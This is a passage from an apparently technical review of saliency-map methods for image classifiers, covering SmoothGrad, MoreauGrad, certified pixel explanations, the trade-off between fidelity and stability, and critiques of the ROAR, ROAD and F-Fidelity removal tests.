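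Liu and colleagues generalise the vote by scoring each pixel by its rank in each noisy copy and averaging the scores. Sparsified SmoothGrad is the case where the scoring rule has a single step. They prove tighter guarantees using Rényi differential privacy, which measures how much a random output reveals about its input. They also cover other measures of an attack's size, including a limit on the largest change to any one pixel, which is closer to what a person would notice. In experiments, their maps were about 10% more robust than Sparsified SmoothGrad, and about twice as robust when computation was very limited.

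### Certifying one pixel at a time

*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2025) certifies each pixel separately, whereas a guarantee that 60 of the top 100 pixels survive does not identify which 60. The method computes a map for each of 100 noisy copies of the image and marks the top K% of pixels in each map as important. It certifies a pixel's label if there is high statistical confidence that the pixel gets that label in more than 75% of noisy copies, and otherwise abstains. With σ = 0.15, a certified label holds for every change to the image of length up to 0.10.

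Anani and colleagues applied this to 12 kinds of map on five ImageNet networks, using 100 photographs. At the level of input pixels, the raw gradient and Integrated Gradients both had certification rates close to zero. Layer-wise relevance propagation and RISE, which hides random parts of the image and records how the output changes, did much better.

Very few pixels kept the same label consistently across the noisy gradient maps, even when the only labels were "top half" and "bottom half". A SmoothGrad map can therefore look clean although the maps it averages barely agree on individual pixels.

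The averaged map may still withstand attack despite its near-zero rate, because an abstention only means that there is no guarantee, and 100 copies is a small sample. At a confidence level of 99.9%, showing that agreement exceeds 75% requires about 89 matching labels out of 100, before any correction for testing thousands of pixels. When Anani and colleagues raised the required agreement to 95%, every method's rate fell to zero. This was unavoidable, since even 100 matching labels out of 100 have a 0.6% chance of occurring when the true agreement is 95%, and the confidence level allows only 0.1%. The comparison between methods is more informative than the rates, because the same rule applied to every method.

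A poor map can also have a high certification rate. When Anani and colleagues took the gradient at the last spatial layer of convolutional networks instead of at the input, nearly all of the map became certifiable. But the map was an almost constant grid pattern, and in a test with four photographs in one image, it was no better than chance at locating the photograph that showed the class.

### MoreauGrad under attack

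Zhang and Farnia ran their attack tests on CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet, using the smooth-activation networks described above. They compared MoreauGrad with the raw gradient, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, Sparsified SmoothGrad, DeepLIFT and RelEx. DeepLIFT passes differences from a reference input backwards through the network, and RelEx learns a mask over the image. For the baselines, they used the settings suggested in the original papers.

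They measured the similarity of the maps before and after the attack in three ways:

- the Euclidean distance between the two maps, after scaling each to length 1
- the share of the top k pixels that stay in the top k
- structural similarity, which compares local patterns of brightness and contrast

Zhang and Farnia report the results as plots and conclude that MoreauGrad outperformed the baselines on these measures. In their example images, the MoreauGrad maps look mostly the same before and after an attack of equal strength. They also plot results for random Gaussian noise in place of a deliberate attack.

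Structural similarity biases the comparison towards sparse maps, because blank areas match each other. If two maps each have 5% non-zero pixels in completely different places, they still agree on 90% of the image. The scaled distance does not have this problem, since two such maps would be about 1.41 apart, the maximum for non-negative maps. MoreauGrad also did well on the scaled distance, so the evidence for it does not depend on structural similarity alone.

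A more serious concern is that the attack may be weaker against MoreauGrad than against the raw gradient. The attack has to differentiate the map with respect to the image, and a MoreauGrad map is the output of a long optimisation loop. The preprint's description of the attack doesn't cover how it handles that loop. A crude approximation would weaken the attack and make the map seem more robust than it is. One way to check would be to test MoreauGrad on images altered by attacks on the other methods.

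A later test was less favourable. Gong, Dou and Farnia (2024), in *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training*, attacked 500 images from ImageNette, an ImageNet subset of ten easy classes. They found that ordinarily trained networks seemed vulnerable to minor attacks even when the maps were smoothed. The smoothing methods they tested were SmoothGrad, Sparsified SmoothGrad and MoreauGrad. Changing how the network was trained helped far more. This is not an independent replication, because Farnia also co-wrote the MoreauGrad paper, and the 2024 paper promotes a competing approach. No independent attack test of MoreauGrad seems to exist.

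Gong and colleagues also found a case where structural similarity was misleading. In a separate test, they retrained the network from a different random start, with a tenth of the training data replaced. Sparsified SmoothGrad scored high on structural similarity, but comparing the top pixels showed that the highlighted regions were different.

The same paper gives figures for the cost of making a map sparse. Gong and colleagues removed the highest-ranked parts of the image step by step and averaged the resulting fall in the network's output for the class. The table shows how much lower this average was for each sparse map than for a map without the sparsity rule:

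| Sparse map | Compared with | 20 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholded raw gradient | Raw gradient | 2.75% | 18.93% | 36.16% |
| Sparsified SmoothGrad | SmoothGrad | 25.34% | 24.84% | 18.13% |
| Sparse MoreauGrad | SmoothGrad | 11.29% | 32.32% | 45.61% |

For the thresholded gradient and Sparse MoreauGrad, the loss grows with the number of steps, as expected for maps with many exact zeros. Once the test has removed all the non-zero pixels, the map does not rank the rest, although some of them still matter to the network. Sparsified SmoothGrad does not show this pattern, probably because its vote shares still rank many of the weaker pixels.

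The last row's claim about the penalty is stronger than the table supports, because Sparse MoreauGrad differs from SmoothGrad in both smoothing and sparsity. Comparing it with plain MoreauGrad would separate the two effects.

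## Does smoothing make a map less faithful to the model?

Smoothing moves a map away from the raw gradient, and stronger smoothing usually moves it further. This makes the map less faithful if the raw gradient is the standard. However, the raw gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes to the image, and a moderately smoothed map can better predict the effect of larger ones. Smoothing can therefore make a map less faithful to the raw gradient while reducing its infidelity, the error in predicting how the model's score changes.

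### Distance from the raw gradient

Ye and Farnia prove a limit on how far SmoothGrad can stray from the raw gradient in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, which first appeared as *On the Trade-Off between Stability and Fidelity of Gaussian-Smoothed Saliency Maps*. For an image with m values, the distance is at most

Λ·σ·√m

The constant Λ, which depends on the norms of the network's weight matrices, limits how fast the gradient can change as the image changes. The noisy copies lie about σ√m from the image, so their gradients differ from the raw gradient by at most Λσ√m on average.

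This argument requires a smooth activation function, a condition missing from the proposition. For a single ReLU, max(0, x), Λ is 1 and the limit on the error is σ. But just to the right of the kink, the raw gradient is 1 and the smoothed gradient is about 0.5. With σ = 0.01, that difference of about 0.5 is about 50 times the limit. The ResNets in Ye and Farnia's main experiments use ReLUs, so the limit doesn't apply to them.

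The limit is also very loose for smooth networks. For a 50-layer network whose weight matrices all have norm 1, and a 224 by 224 colour image with σ = 0.15, the limit is about 2,850, but two gradients of such a network can never differ by more than 2. A rising limit also doesn't prove that the error rises. For a linear score, the error is zero at every noise level.

Ye and Farnia's measurements are better evidence. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the average distance between the smoothed and unsmoothed maps rose consistently with σ, for both the raw gradient and Integrated Gradients.

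Zhang and Farnia made the same kind of measurement for MoreauGrad. Its distance from the raw gradient grew smoothly as they raised ρ from 0 to 10, with values similar to SmoothGrad's for σ between 0 and 0.2. Integrated Gradients, which isn't designed as a smoothing method, had an average distance of 0.34 on CIFAR-10 and 0.40 on ImageNet. If the maps were scaled to length 1, as in the paper's attack tests, these two distances correspond to angles of about 20 and 23 degrees.

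Ye and Farnia call this distance an error, while Zhang and Farnia suggest that moving away from the raw gradient could be linked to better visual quality and robustness. The distance alone can't show which interpretation is right, because it doesn't distinguish removing noise from removing information.

### What smoothing gains in stability

Ye and Farnia also proved that smoothing makes maps more stable. They consider two training sets that differ in one example and limit how much that example can affect the map. For SmoothGrad, the limit shrinks in proportion to

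σ^(−1/(βc + 1))

where β measures how sharply the training loss curves as the weights change, and c sets the size of the training steps. If βc = 1, halving the limit takes four times as much noise, and if βc = 4, it takes 32 times as much. The paper's introduction describes the improvement as a factor of 1/σ, but that holds only when βc is close to zero.

The proof relies on Stein's identity, which expresses the SmoothGrad map in terms of scores instead of gradients. If two networks' scores typically differ by δ on the noisy copies, their SmoothGrad maps differ by at most δ/σ. Smoothing therefore shrinks gradient differences that barely affect the scores. For example, suppose one network computes 0.5x and another computes 0.5x + 0.001·sin(1000x). Their raw gradients can differ by 1, but with σ = 0.15 their SmoothGrad maps differ by less than 0.007.

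Ye and Farnia tested stability by training two ResNet-50 networks on separate sets of 500,000 ImageNet images and comparing their maps for the same test images. The distance between the two maps fell consistently as σ rose. This is weaker evidence of stability than it looks, because the distance formula doesn't correct for the maps' magnitude. Averaging gradients that partly cancel makes the values in a map smaller, and halving the values in both maps would halve the distance between them without changing how either map looks.

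Ye and Farnia also used two measures that depend less on size, structural similarity and the overlap of the 500 highest-ranked pixels. The overlap is the number of pixels in both sets divided by the number in either. The table gives averages over 512 test images or a similar random subset, with σ set to 15% of the pixel range and 100 copies. The last two rows compare Swin-T, a transformer, with ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network.

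| Map | Similarity, unsmoothed | Similarity, smoothed | Overlap, unsmoothed | Overlap, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.163 | 0.227 | 0.061 | 0.122 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.270 | 0.326 | 0.085 | 0.163 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.872 | 0.846 | 0.110 | 0.158 |
| MoreauGrad | 0.621 | 0.785 | 0.118 | 0.156 |
| Raw gradient, Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T | 0.201 | 0.201 | 0.047 | 0.100 |
| Integrated Gradients, Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T | 0.268 | 0.242 | 0.053 | 0.121 |

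Smoothing the raw gradient roughly doubled the overlap between the two networks' top 500 pixels, from about 57 shared pixels to about 109, where chance would give about 5. Even after smoothing, nearly four-fifths of the top pixels differed.

Smoothing didn't always raise the structural similarity between two networks' maps. The similarity fell for Grad-CAM, which Ye and Farnia attribute to images where smoothing changed one network's map a lot and the other's hardly at all. For Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T, it stayed the same for the raw gradient and fell for Integrated Gradients. But the overlap of the top pixels rose in every case they tested, including for networks trained with different recipes.

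MoreauGrad without added noise had an overlap of 0.118, almost the same as SmoothGrad's 0.122. Adding noise to MoreauGrad raised the overlap to 0.156. This suggests that the search for a proximal point also stabilises a map, even though ReLU networks don't generally meet the condition for MoreauGrad's smoothness guarantee.

Ye and Farnia report that smoothing stabilises the maps most on these two measures when σ is well chosen, so more noise isn't always better. The uncorrected distance, however, kept falling as σ increased. This difference may be due to the maps shrinking.

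They also describe the trade-off in statistical terms, using ten networks trained on separate parts of ImageNet. As σ rises, the variance between networks falls and the bias grows. But they define bias as the distance from each network's own unsmoothed map, so smoothing can only add to it. The average map over many networks is a more natural target if the aim is to find what the networks have in common. One network's smoothed map might be closer to that average than its raw gradient.

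### Predicting larger changes

Infidelity compares a map's predictions with the score's actual changes, so it can be measured without assuming that the raw gradient is right. Yeh and colleagues use a two-pixel example to show how smoothing can reduce infidelity. The gradient with respect to the pixels a and b is (1, 0) when the whole-number part of |a − b| is even and (0, 1) when it is odd.

At (20, 11.9), the score is 16 and the gradient is (1, 0). Raising b to 15.9 raises the score to 18, although the gradient predicts no change. SmoothGrad with very wide noise gives about (0.5, 0.5), which correctly predicts this rise of 2. For a small enough change, the raw gradient is more accurate. Raising b by 0.05 leaves the score at 16, as the raw gradient predicts, while the smoothed map predicts a rise of 0.025.

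Yeh and colleagues also derived the map with the lowest infidelity for any given set of changes to the image. It is a weighted average of gradients along the straight lines between the original image and the changed images. Unless the changes are infinitesimal, this makes it a kind of smoothed map, though not necessarily the SmoothGrad map.

They then proved two theorems about smoothing. The first concerns sensitivity, the largest change in the map within a fixed distance of the image. A smoothed map's sensitivity is at most the average sensitivity of the original maps at the surrounding images. Smoothing can still increase sensitivity at some images. For a ReLU at x = −3, the raw gradient is zero everywhere within a distance of 1, so its sensitivity is zero. With σ = 1, the smoothed gradient rises from 0.001 at x = −3 to 0.023 at x = −2.

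The second theorem states that the smoothed map's infidelity is at most

C₂ / (1 − 2√C₁)

times the average infidelity of the original maps at the surrounding images. C₁ is small if the score responds to the chosen changes in nearly the same way at all these images, compared with the errors that the maps make. C₂ is at most 1, and it is small if the maps at different images make errors in opposite directions, which cancel in the average. Smoothing therefore helps when the map fluctuates much more than the score's actual response. With C₁ = 0.04, for example, the theorem guarantees an improvement on the average if C₂ is below 0.6.

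The paper requires C₁ ≤ 1/√2, which is too weak a condition. At C₁ = 0.5 the formula is negative, but an average squared error can't be negative. The formula makes sense only for C₁ below 1/4. Keeping a term that the proof drops gives C₂/(1 − √C₁)², which is slightly tighter and holds for any C₁ below 1.

### How much infidelity falls in practice

Yeh and colleagues smoothed with uniform noise instead of Gaussian noise. They changed each pixel by up to 0.2 in either direction (a standard deviation of about 0.115) and averaged the maps from 200 noisy copies. They rescaled each map to minimize its infidelity, so shrinking a map brought no advantage. For the first row below, the change used to measure infidelity replaced the whole digit with noise around a blank image. For the other rows, the change blanked out a random square, and they multiplied each map by the image.

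| Test | Sensitivity, raw | Sensitivity, smoothed | Infidelity, raw | Infidelity, smoothed | Infidelity, optimised map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, whole image | 0.86 | 0.23 | 4.12 | 1.84 | 0.51 |
| MNIST, squares | 0.56 | 0.28 | 2.38 | 1.89 | 0.46 |
| CIFAR-10, squares | 1.15 | 1.15 | 15.99 | 13.94 | 2.27 |
| ImageNet, squares | 1.16 | 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.04 |

The last column shows results for a map computed to minimise infidelity for those particular changes. SmoothGrad closed 63% of the gap between the raw gradient and that map on the first test, and about 26%, 15% and 5% on the three tests with squares. Sensitivity on CIFAR-10 didn't change, although Yeh and colleagues conclude that SmoothGrad improved both sensitivity and infidelity on every dataset. The ImageNet improvement of 0.01, averaged over 50 images, is too small to mean much.

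These results are good evidence that smoothing need not make a map worse at predicting larger changes. But the optimised map did several times better than SmoothGrad on every test, so the evidence that SmoothGrad is a good way to predict them is much weaker.

Fidelity also depends on the amount of smoothing. When Yeh and colleagues raised the noise radius from 0.1 to 2.0 on MNIST, sensitivity kept falling, but infidelity fell at first and then gradually rose. So smoothing improves both up to a point, after which more smoothing makes the map more stable but less faithful.

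They also tested whether lower infidelity helps people understand a network. They trained one network to recognise birds and frogs from the picture alone and another to recognise them from a caption beside the picture. Sixteen people then looked at maps and tried to work out whether each network used the picture or the caption.

| Map | Infidelity | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.55 | 47% |
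| SmoothGrad | 0.38 | 50% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.35 | 53% |
| Optimised map | 0.00 | 88% |

The order matches, but each person judged only two networks per method, giving 32 answers in total. The raw gradient and SmoothGrad differ by one answer, and guessing would be right 50% of the time. Only the optimised map clearly helped, and Yeh and colleagues had built it to predict the effect of removing one half or the other, which is almost the question they asked participants.

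### One method with different neighbourhoods

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) treats a map as the weights of a simple linear model that imitates the network near one input. A method is then defined by its neighbourhood (the inputs on which the linear model should match the network) and by how it measures the mismatch.

For SmoothGrad, the neighbourhood is the set of noisy copies, and the mismatch is the squared distance between the network's gradient and the linear model's weights w:

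E‖∇S(x + ε) − w‖²

The w that minimises this is the average gradient, which is SmoothGrad. As σ shrinks to zero, it becomes the raw gradient. On this view, the raw gradient comes from the same method with the smallest possible neighbourhood, and is not the true map that SmoothGrad distorts.

The formula also shows how good the imitation is. The mismatch that remains at the best w is the sum of the VarGrad values over all pixels. In the three-pixel example with σ = 0.1, this sum is 8 and the average squared length of the gradient is 36, so the best w leaves 22% of the squared gradient unexplained. The gradients used for a SmoothGrad map also give this percentage, with almost no extra computation. A high value indicates that no single map describes the neighbourhood well.

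It also shows how much sparsity increases the mismatch. The mismatch is ‖w − SmoothGrad‖² plus a constant, so setting a SmoothGrad value to zero adds the square of that value. Han and colleagues suggest a sparse version of SmoothGrad that adds a penalty for each non-zero weight. This version has a simple closed-form solution, although they state that it has none. With a penalty of κ per non-zero weight, the solution keeps each SmoothGrad value whose absolute value is greater than √κ and sets the rest to zero.

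Han and colleagues proved a no free lunch theorem for explanations. If a network isn't linear, any linear explanation, however accurate in one neighbourhood, makes a large error in some other neighbourhood. The proof finds an input where the explanation fails and builds a neighbourhood that includes it. The theorem means that we can't say which map is best without specifying a neighbourhood. Some maps can still be better than others, because the neighbourhood built in the proof may be of no practical interest.

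They illustrated the theorem on two tabular datasets, on life expectancy in different countries and home-equity loans, by changing the features that each method ranked as important or unimportant. When they replaced features with zero, LIME, Integrated Gradients and three other methods did best, but when they added Gaussian noise, SmoothGrad and the raw gradient did best. SmoothGrad and the raw gradient gave similar results on these data, so the experiment doesn't help much in choosing between them.

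This account fits MoreauGrad less well. Its map is the exact raw gradient at the proximal point, so it describes tiny changes to a slightly different image. Zhang and Farnia's quantitative tests cover robustness and distance from the raw gradient but not infidelity, so it is unknown whether MoreauGrad predicts the effects of larger changes better than the raw gradient does.

### Is the raw gradient the right standard?

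The best argument for the raw gradient is that it involves no choices. It is the derivative of the network's actual score at the original image. SmoothGrad depends on σ, so a user who dislikes one map can try another setting. Smoothing can also hide a network's strong response to a faint pattern, which the raw gradient can reveal, because the added noise may wipe out the pattern.

The weakness of this standard is that it is exact only for very small changes to the image. In an 8-bit image, the smallest change to one colour value is 1/255 of the range, or about 0.004. In Hanin and Rolnick's small networks, the nearest kink was about that far away, and it got closer as the number of neurons grew. In a large network, the raw gradient may be exact only for changes too small to store in an image file. It can still be a good approximation for larger changes if the gradient changes little at each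 kink, but then smoothing wouldn't change the map much either.

The three-pixel example shows where one map becomes more accurate than the other. Suppose the input is (0.6, 0.5, 0.49) and the third pixel becomes either brighter or darker by the same amount, with equal probability. The table shows the typical (root-mean-square) error in each map's prediction of the change in score.

| Change to the third pixel | Raw gradient | SmoothGrad, σ = 0.1 |
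|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0 | 0.009 |
| 0.02 | 0.028 | 0.027 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| 0.3 | 0.82 | 0.58 |

The raw gradient is more accurate for changes below about 0.019, and SmoothGrad is more accurate above that. Neither is accurate for large changes. Brightening the pixel switches the ReLU on and darkening it doesn't, so a single number can't describe both directions.

Yeh and colleagues also proved that a map can't fluctuate much faster than the score without giving poor predictions for some images. At (0.6, 0.5, 0.49), the raw gradient predicts that brightening the third pixel by 0.1 will raise the score by 0.01, but the true rise is 0.37. At (0.6, 0.5, 0.51), it correctly predicts a rise of 0.41. When two nearby images respond to a change in nearly the same way but their maps predict very different effects, at least one of the predictions must be poor.

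*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) argues more generally that, without assumptions about the network, common methods for explaining a single prediction reveal nothing new about the function it computes. They become informative if the function is known to be simple or robust. SmoothGrad is less exposed to this problem than the raw gradient because tiny fluctuations in the score barely affect it. But it still reduces the network's behaviour over a whole neighbourhood to one number per pixel.

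### Which map for which use

Ye and Farnia recommend high gradient fidelity for debugging and high stability for discovering facts about the world. The second recommendation is sound, and smoothing does make maps more stable. But the maps' top pixels still differ so much that smoothing can't replace training several networks and comparing their maps. Even agreement between those maps isn't proof, because the networks may share the same mistake.

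The advice on debugging is more doubtful. Debugging does require a map of the particular network that made the mistake, but the question is usually how a large change to the image would affect the network's answer. For example, Zhang and Farnia used Sparse MoreauGrad to explain why a network mistook a gas pump for a tricycle and a church for a restaurant. The maps highlighted a person between two wheels in the first photograph and people on benches in the second. The natural reading is that the network would have answered differently without these people. Removing them from the photographs and running the network again could confirm this, but checking how close the maps are to the raw gradient can't.

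For such questions, it makes more sense to measure the effect of hiding parts of the image, or to compute a map that minimises infidelity for those changes. When Yeh and colleagues blanked out squares in ImageNet images, their optimised map had about a sixth of the infidelity of either the raw gradient or SmoothGrad.

The raw gradient is the right choice when the changes to the image are tiny. An attacker can start from it to alter the score with an invisible change, and a defender can use it to look for the pixels most vulnerable to such an attack. SmoothGrad fits best when the changes resemble its own noise. If a camera adds independent Gaussian noise with a known standard deviation σ to every pixel, SmoothGrad with the same σ gives the best linear prediction of how that noise will affect the score.

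In other cases, a user can choose σ by deciding which input changes matter and comparing the infidelity of maps made at several noise levels. Once the maps are computed, the comparison requires only forward passes through the network. Yeh and colleagues used 1,000 sampled changes per image, and a user can reuse the same samples for every map.

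## Do smoothed maps pick out the pixels the model relies on?

A removal test deletes the pixels that a map ranks highest and measures how much accuracy falls. Unlike infidelity, it depends only on how the map ranks the pixels. In Hooker and colleagues' tests, plain SmoothGrad did no better than a random ranking, while SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better. These measurements are solid, but it is doubtful how much they reveal about the network.

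### Removing pixels and retraining

A network trained only on intact images may fail when pixels are replaced, whichever pixels they are. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the drop came from the altered images being unfamiliar to the original network rather than from lost information.

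Their test, called ROAR (short for "remove and retrain"), therefore works as follows:

1. Compute a map for every training and test image, and rank the pixels.
2. Replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. The lower the accuracy, the better the ranking.

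The experiments used three sets of photographs: ImageNet, Birdsnap (bird species) and Food-101 (dishes). They compared 18 ways of ranking pixels, based on the raw gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop. The smoothed versions used 15 noisy copies of each photograph. Two controls did not use the network: a random order and an edge-detecting filter. Each result is an average over five networks trained on the same altered dataset, and the variation between runs was small.

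The table shows accuracy after removing the top 90% of pixels, with all the maps based on the raw gradient.

| Ranking | Birdsnap | Food-101 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 66.7% | 84.5% |
| Random order | 38.1% | 68.4% |
| Edge filter | 44.3% | 69.6% |
| Raw gradient | 56.1% | 78.4% |
| SmoothGrad | 65.0% | 83.1% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 12.4% | 8.3% |
| VarGrad | 9.2% | 15.7% |

The pattern on ImageNet was similar, with 11.1% for SmoothGrad-Squared and 10.4% for VarGrad.

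### Did the test rank signed values?

In the SmoothGrad row, deleting 90% of the pixels in the map's order caused a drop of less than two percentage points, whereas deleting them at random caused a drop of 16 to 29. A map unrelated to the network should do about as well as the random order. To do this much worse, a ranking has to place some of the most useful pixels last.

That is what happens if the ranking keeps the gradient's sign. The most positive values come first, values near zero in the middle, and the most negative values last. The 10% of pixels that survive are then the ones with the most negative gradients, which may matter as much as the most positive ones. Hooker and colleagues don't offer this explanation for SmoothGrad's result, but they write that squaring makes the ranking depend only on magnitude, which implies that they ranked the unsquared maps by signed value.

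Their accuracies point the same way. They also ran the reverse test, in which they kept the top-ranked pixels and replaced the rest, so one can compare the two ends of each ranking:

| Ranking | Birdsnap, only top 10% kept | Birdsnap, only bottom 10% kept | Food-101, only top 10% kept | Food-101, only bottom 10% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 37.2% | 38.1% | 68.1% | 68.4% |
| Raw gradient | 57.5% | 56.1% | 78.8% | 78.4% |
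| SmoothGrad | 64.6% | 65.0% | 83.3% | 83.1% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 55.3% | 12.4% | 73.1% | 8.3% |

The top and bottom tenths of pixels in the SmoothGrad ranking preserve almost exactly the same accuracy, and both preserve far more than a random tenth. In a ranking by magnitude, one end should preserve more accuracy than the other, as it does for SmoothGrad-Squared.

The finding that SmoothGrad ranks pixels worse than chance applies to signed values. It is weak evidence about the usual heat map for photographs, which shows absolute values. In the reverse test, plain SmoothGrad beat SmoothGrad-Squared, though Hooker and colleagues consider that test weak because most methods score within a narrow range.

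As a control, they squared the single, unaveraged maps, which went from worse than random to slightly better than random. Squaring alone therefore can't explain the success of SmoothGrad-Squared. But they didn't test the most relevant case, averaging first, as SmoothGrad does, and then ranking by magnitude. Without that test, we can't tell how much of the gap between SmoothGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared comes from ignoring the sign and how much from averaging squares.

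Whether to drop the sign also depends on the task. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, found that taking absolute values and rescaling worked well in removal tests on photographs. It did poorly at choosing which pixels to delete to turn a handwritten 8 into a 3, because that requires knowing which pixels count for one digit and against the other.

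VarGrad does about as well as SmoothGrad-Squared, which is harder to explain because VarGrad measures only the gradient's fluctuations. Either the gradient of a real network fluctuates most at the pixels that matter, or VarGrad scores well on the test for some other reason.

### What retraining measures

Hooker and colleagues checked their test on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the class. They deleted the features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it stayed level until all 12 were gone. They concluded that the test detects a bad ranking only if the model is retrained.

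This result can also be read as showing that the original model relies on the 12 uninformative features. All 16 features in the data also share a strong random disturbance. The least-squares weights on the 12 uninformative features are generally non-zero, because these features help the model estimate the disturbance and subtract it from the other four. Deleting them therefore breaks the original model, but a retrained model can remove the disturbance using the four informative features alone.

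Retraining therefore tests where the images carry information about the class, rather than which pixels the original network uses. These can differ in photographs too. Suppose a network recognises a dog by its face alone. A faithful map highlights the face, but after the tester deletes the face, a new network may learn to recognise the dog by its tail, and accuracy hardly falls. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant features can hide a good ranking, which is one reason they test several levels of removal. Srinivas and Fleuret object that the retrained network may use parts of the image that the original one ignored.

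Not retraining also causes a problem, as the fall to 0.5% shows. When Srinivas and Fleuret deleted the highest-ranked pixels without retraining, several methods looked no better than random deletion, because scattered black dots easily confuse a network. They tried to reduce this problem by blacking out the lowest-ranked pixels instead and checking that the output changed little.

### Blurry maps get better scores

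Hooker and colleagues noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad seemed to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels spread more widely over the image. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2026) investigated whether the shape of the removed regions could explain the scores.

They compared two ways of deleting pixels that don't depend on the network or the image. One deletes scattered pixels at random, like the random control in the 2019 study. The other deletes a single randomly placed rectangle. The table shows accuracy after retraining on CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs.

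| Share of pixels deleted | Scattered pixels | One rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 30% | 72.7% | 43.8% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 70% | 67.7% | 17.1% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

A network can fill in scattered gaps from the neighbouring pixels, but it can't reconstruct a bird's head from the sky around it. The random rectangle's scores therefore look excellent even though it contains no information about the model. With SmoothGrad-Squared, accuracy on Birdsnap was 33.0% after 50% of pixels were removed and 12.4% after 90%. The comparison shows that scattered random pixels were too easy a control, but not that a random rectangle would have beaten SmoothGrad-Squared, because the datasets and training differ.

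Song and colleagues then blurred finished maps before ranking the pixels. They used a Gaussian filter with a standard deviation of one pixel, or replaced each value with the largest one in the 3-by-3 square around it. Neither operation uses the network, so by the data processing inequality, neither can add information about it. The researchers ran the test on three datasets with nine kinds of map and three levels of removal, for 81 comparisons. Gaussian blurring lowered the retrained accuracy, and so improved the score, in 76 of them, and the 3-by-3 filter did so in 74.

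They repeated the experiment with ROAD ("remove and debias"), a variant meant to fix another weakness of ROAR. The outline of the holes can reveal the class, for example if they trace the shape of a bird. ROAD fills each hole with a noisy blend of the neighbouring pixels, which makes the outline harder to see. Blurring still improved the score in 78 of 81 comparisons, and the 3-by-3 filter improved it in 76.

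These counts record only the direction of each change, and many of the changes were small. The improvements may also be deserved. Blurring adds no information, but it averages out noise, so it could make a noisy map's ranking more accurate if neighbouring pixels tend to matter about equally. The random rectangles are stronger evidence of a bias, because they contain no signal for the blurring to bring out.

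When Song and colleagues compared methods without adding any blur, the variation between neighbouring pixels explained 82–95% of the variance in retrained accuracy. That is a close fit, but each figure rests on only about ten methods. A faithful map would also be blotchy if the network relies on connected regions such as heads and wings, which it may.

Guided Backprop's results are another reason to doubt this test. On Birdsnap, its squared and variance versions produced the lowest accuracy at 90% removal, 5.2% each. Yet *On the Coherency of Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Explanations* (Vandersmissen and Oramas, 2024) recounts earlier findings that Guided Backprop partly reconstructs the image instead of explaining the prediction. A method can apparently do very well in this test by finding the bird, whether or not it explains the network's prediction.

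### The two-pixel counterexample

Song and colleagues also prove that a map can lose all its information about the model and still get a better score. Their example is an image of two pixels, each equally likely to be black or white. The class is the colour of the first pixel, and the second pixel is irrelevant.

Suppose the map is (2, 1) for half of the models and (1, 2) for the other half, so it reveals exactly which pixel the model treats as important. The test deletes the higher-ranked pixel:

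- With the map (2, 1), it deletes the first pixel. The class is lost, and a retrained network can only guess, with 50% accuracy.
- With the map (1, 2), it deletes the second pixel. The class is still visible, and a retrained network reaches 100%.

The average accuracy is 75%. Suppose we now change every map by the same rule, giving the first pixel the sum of the two values and the second pixel slightly less. Both maps become (3, 2.9). The test then always deletes the first pixel, and accuracy falls to 50%, which counts as an improvement. But the map is now identical for every model, so it carries no information about any particular one.

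The rule works only because it happens to favour the pixel that determines the class. A rule that favoured the second pixel would raise accuracy to 100%. The example therefore proves that a misleading improvement is possible, but it doesn't show that such improvements are common. In photographs, though, preferring connected regions is fairly safe because the object is usually a connected region.

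The accuracies behind the 2019 ranking are therefore still valid, but they don't support the usual conclusion that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad describe the network better than SmoothGrad or the raw gradient. They show that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad find regions whose removal destroys information about the class. The two methods may also describe the network better, but testing this would require comparing their maps with equally blotchy maps made without any information from the network.

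### A test that fine-tunes once

Retraining a network for every method is also slow. In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) instead fine-tune the network once, on images with up to 10% of their pixels deleted at random. These deletions don't depend on any saliency map, so they can't leak information from one. The test then deletes a random half of the top-ranked pixels, but never more than 10% of the image, and averages the results over 50 random choices.

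Before the extra training, deleting 10% of the pixels at random cut a ResNet's accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, from 73.2% to 41.8%. After this fine-tuning, accuracy stayed at about 73% with or without the deletions.

To check their test, Zheng and colleagues degraded SmoothGrad-Squared maps with random noise at six levels, from none to the maximum. A map with more noise must be worse, so the correct order is known. They did the same with Grad-CAM maps. The table shows the rank correlation between the correct order and the order each test gave when deleting the top pixels. A value of −1 means the test's order was exactly right, and +1 means it was exactly backwards.

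| Test | SmoothGrad-Squared, CIFAR-100 | SmoothGrad-Squared, Tiny ImageNet | Grad-CAM, CIFAR-100 | Grad-CAM, Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion without retraining | −0.68 | −0.69 | 0.81 | −0.97 |
| ROAR | −0.66 | −0.83 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| F-Fidelity | −1.00 | −1.00 | −0.60 | −1.00 |

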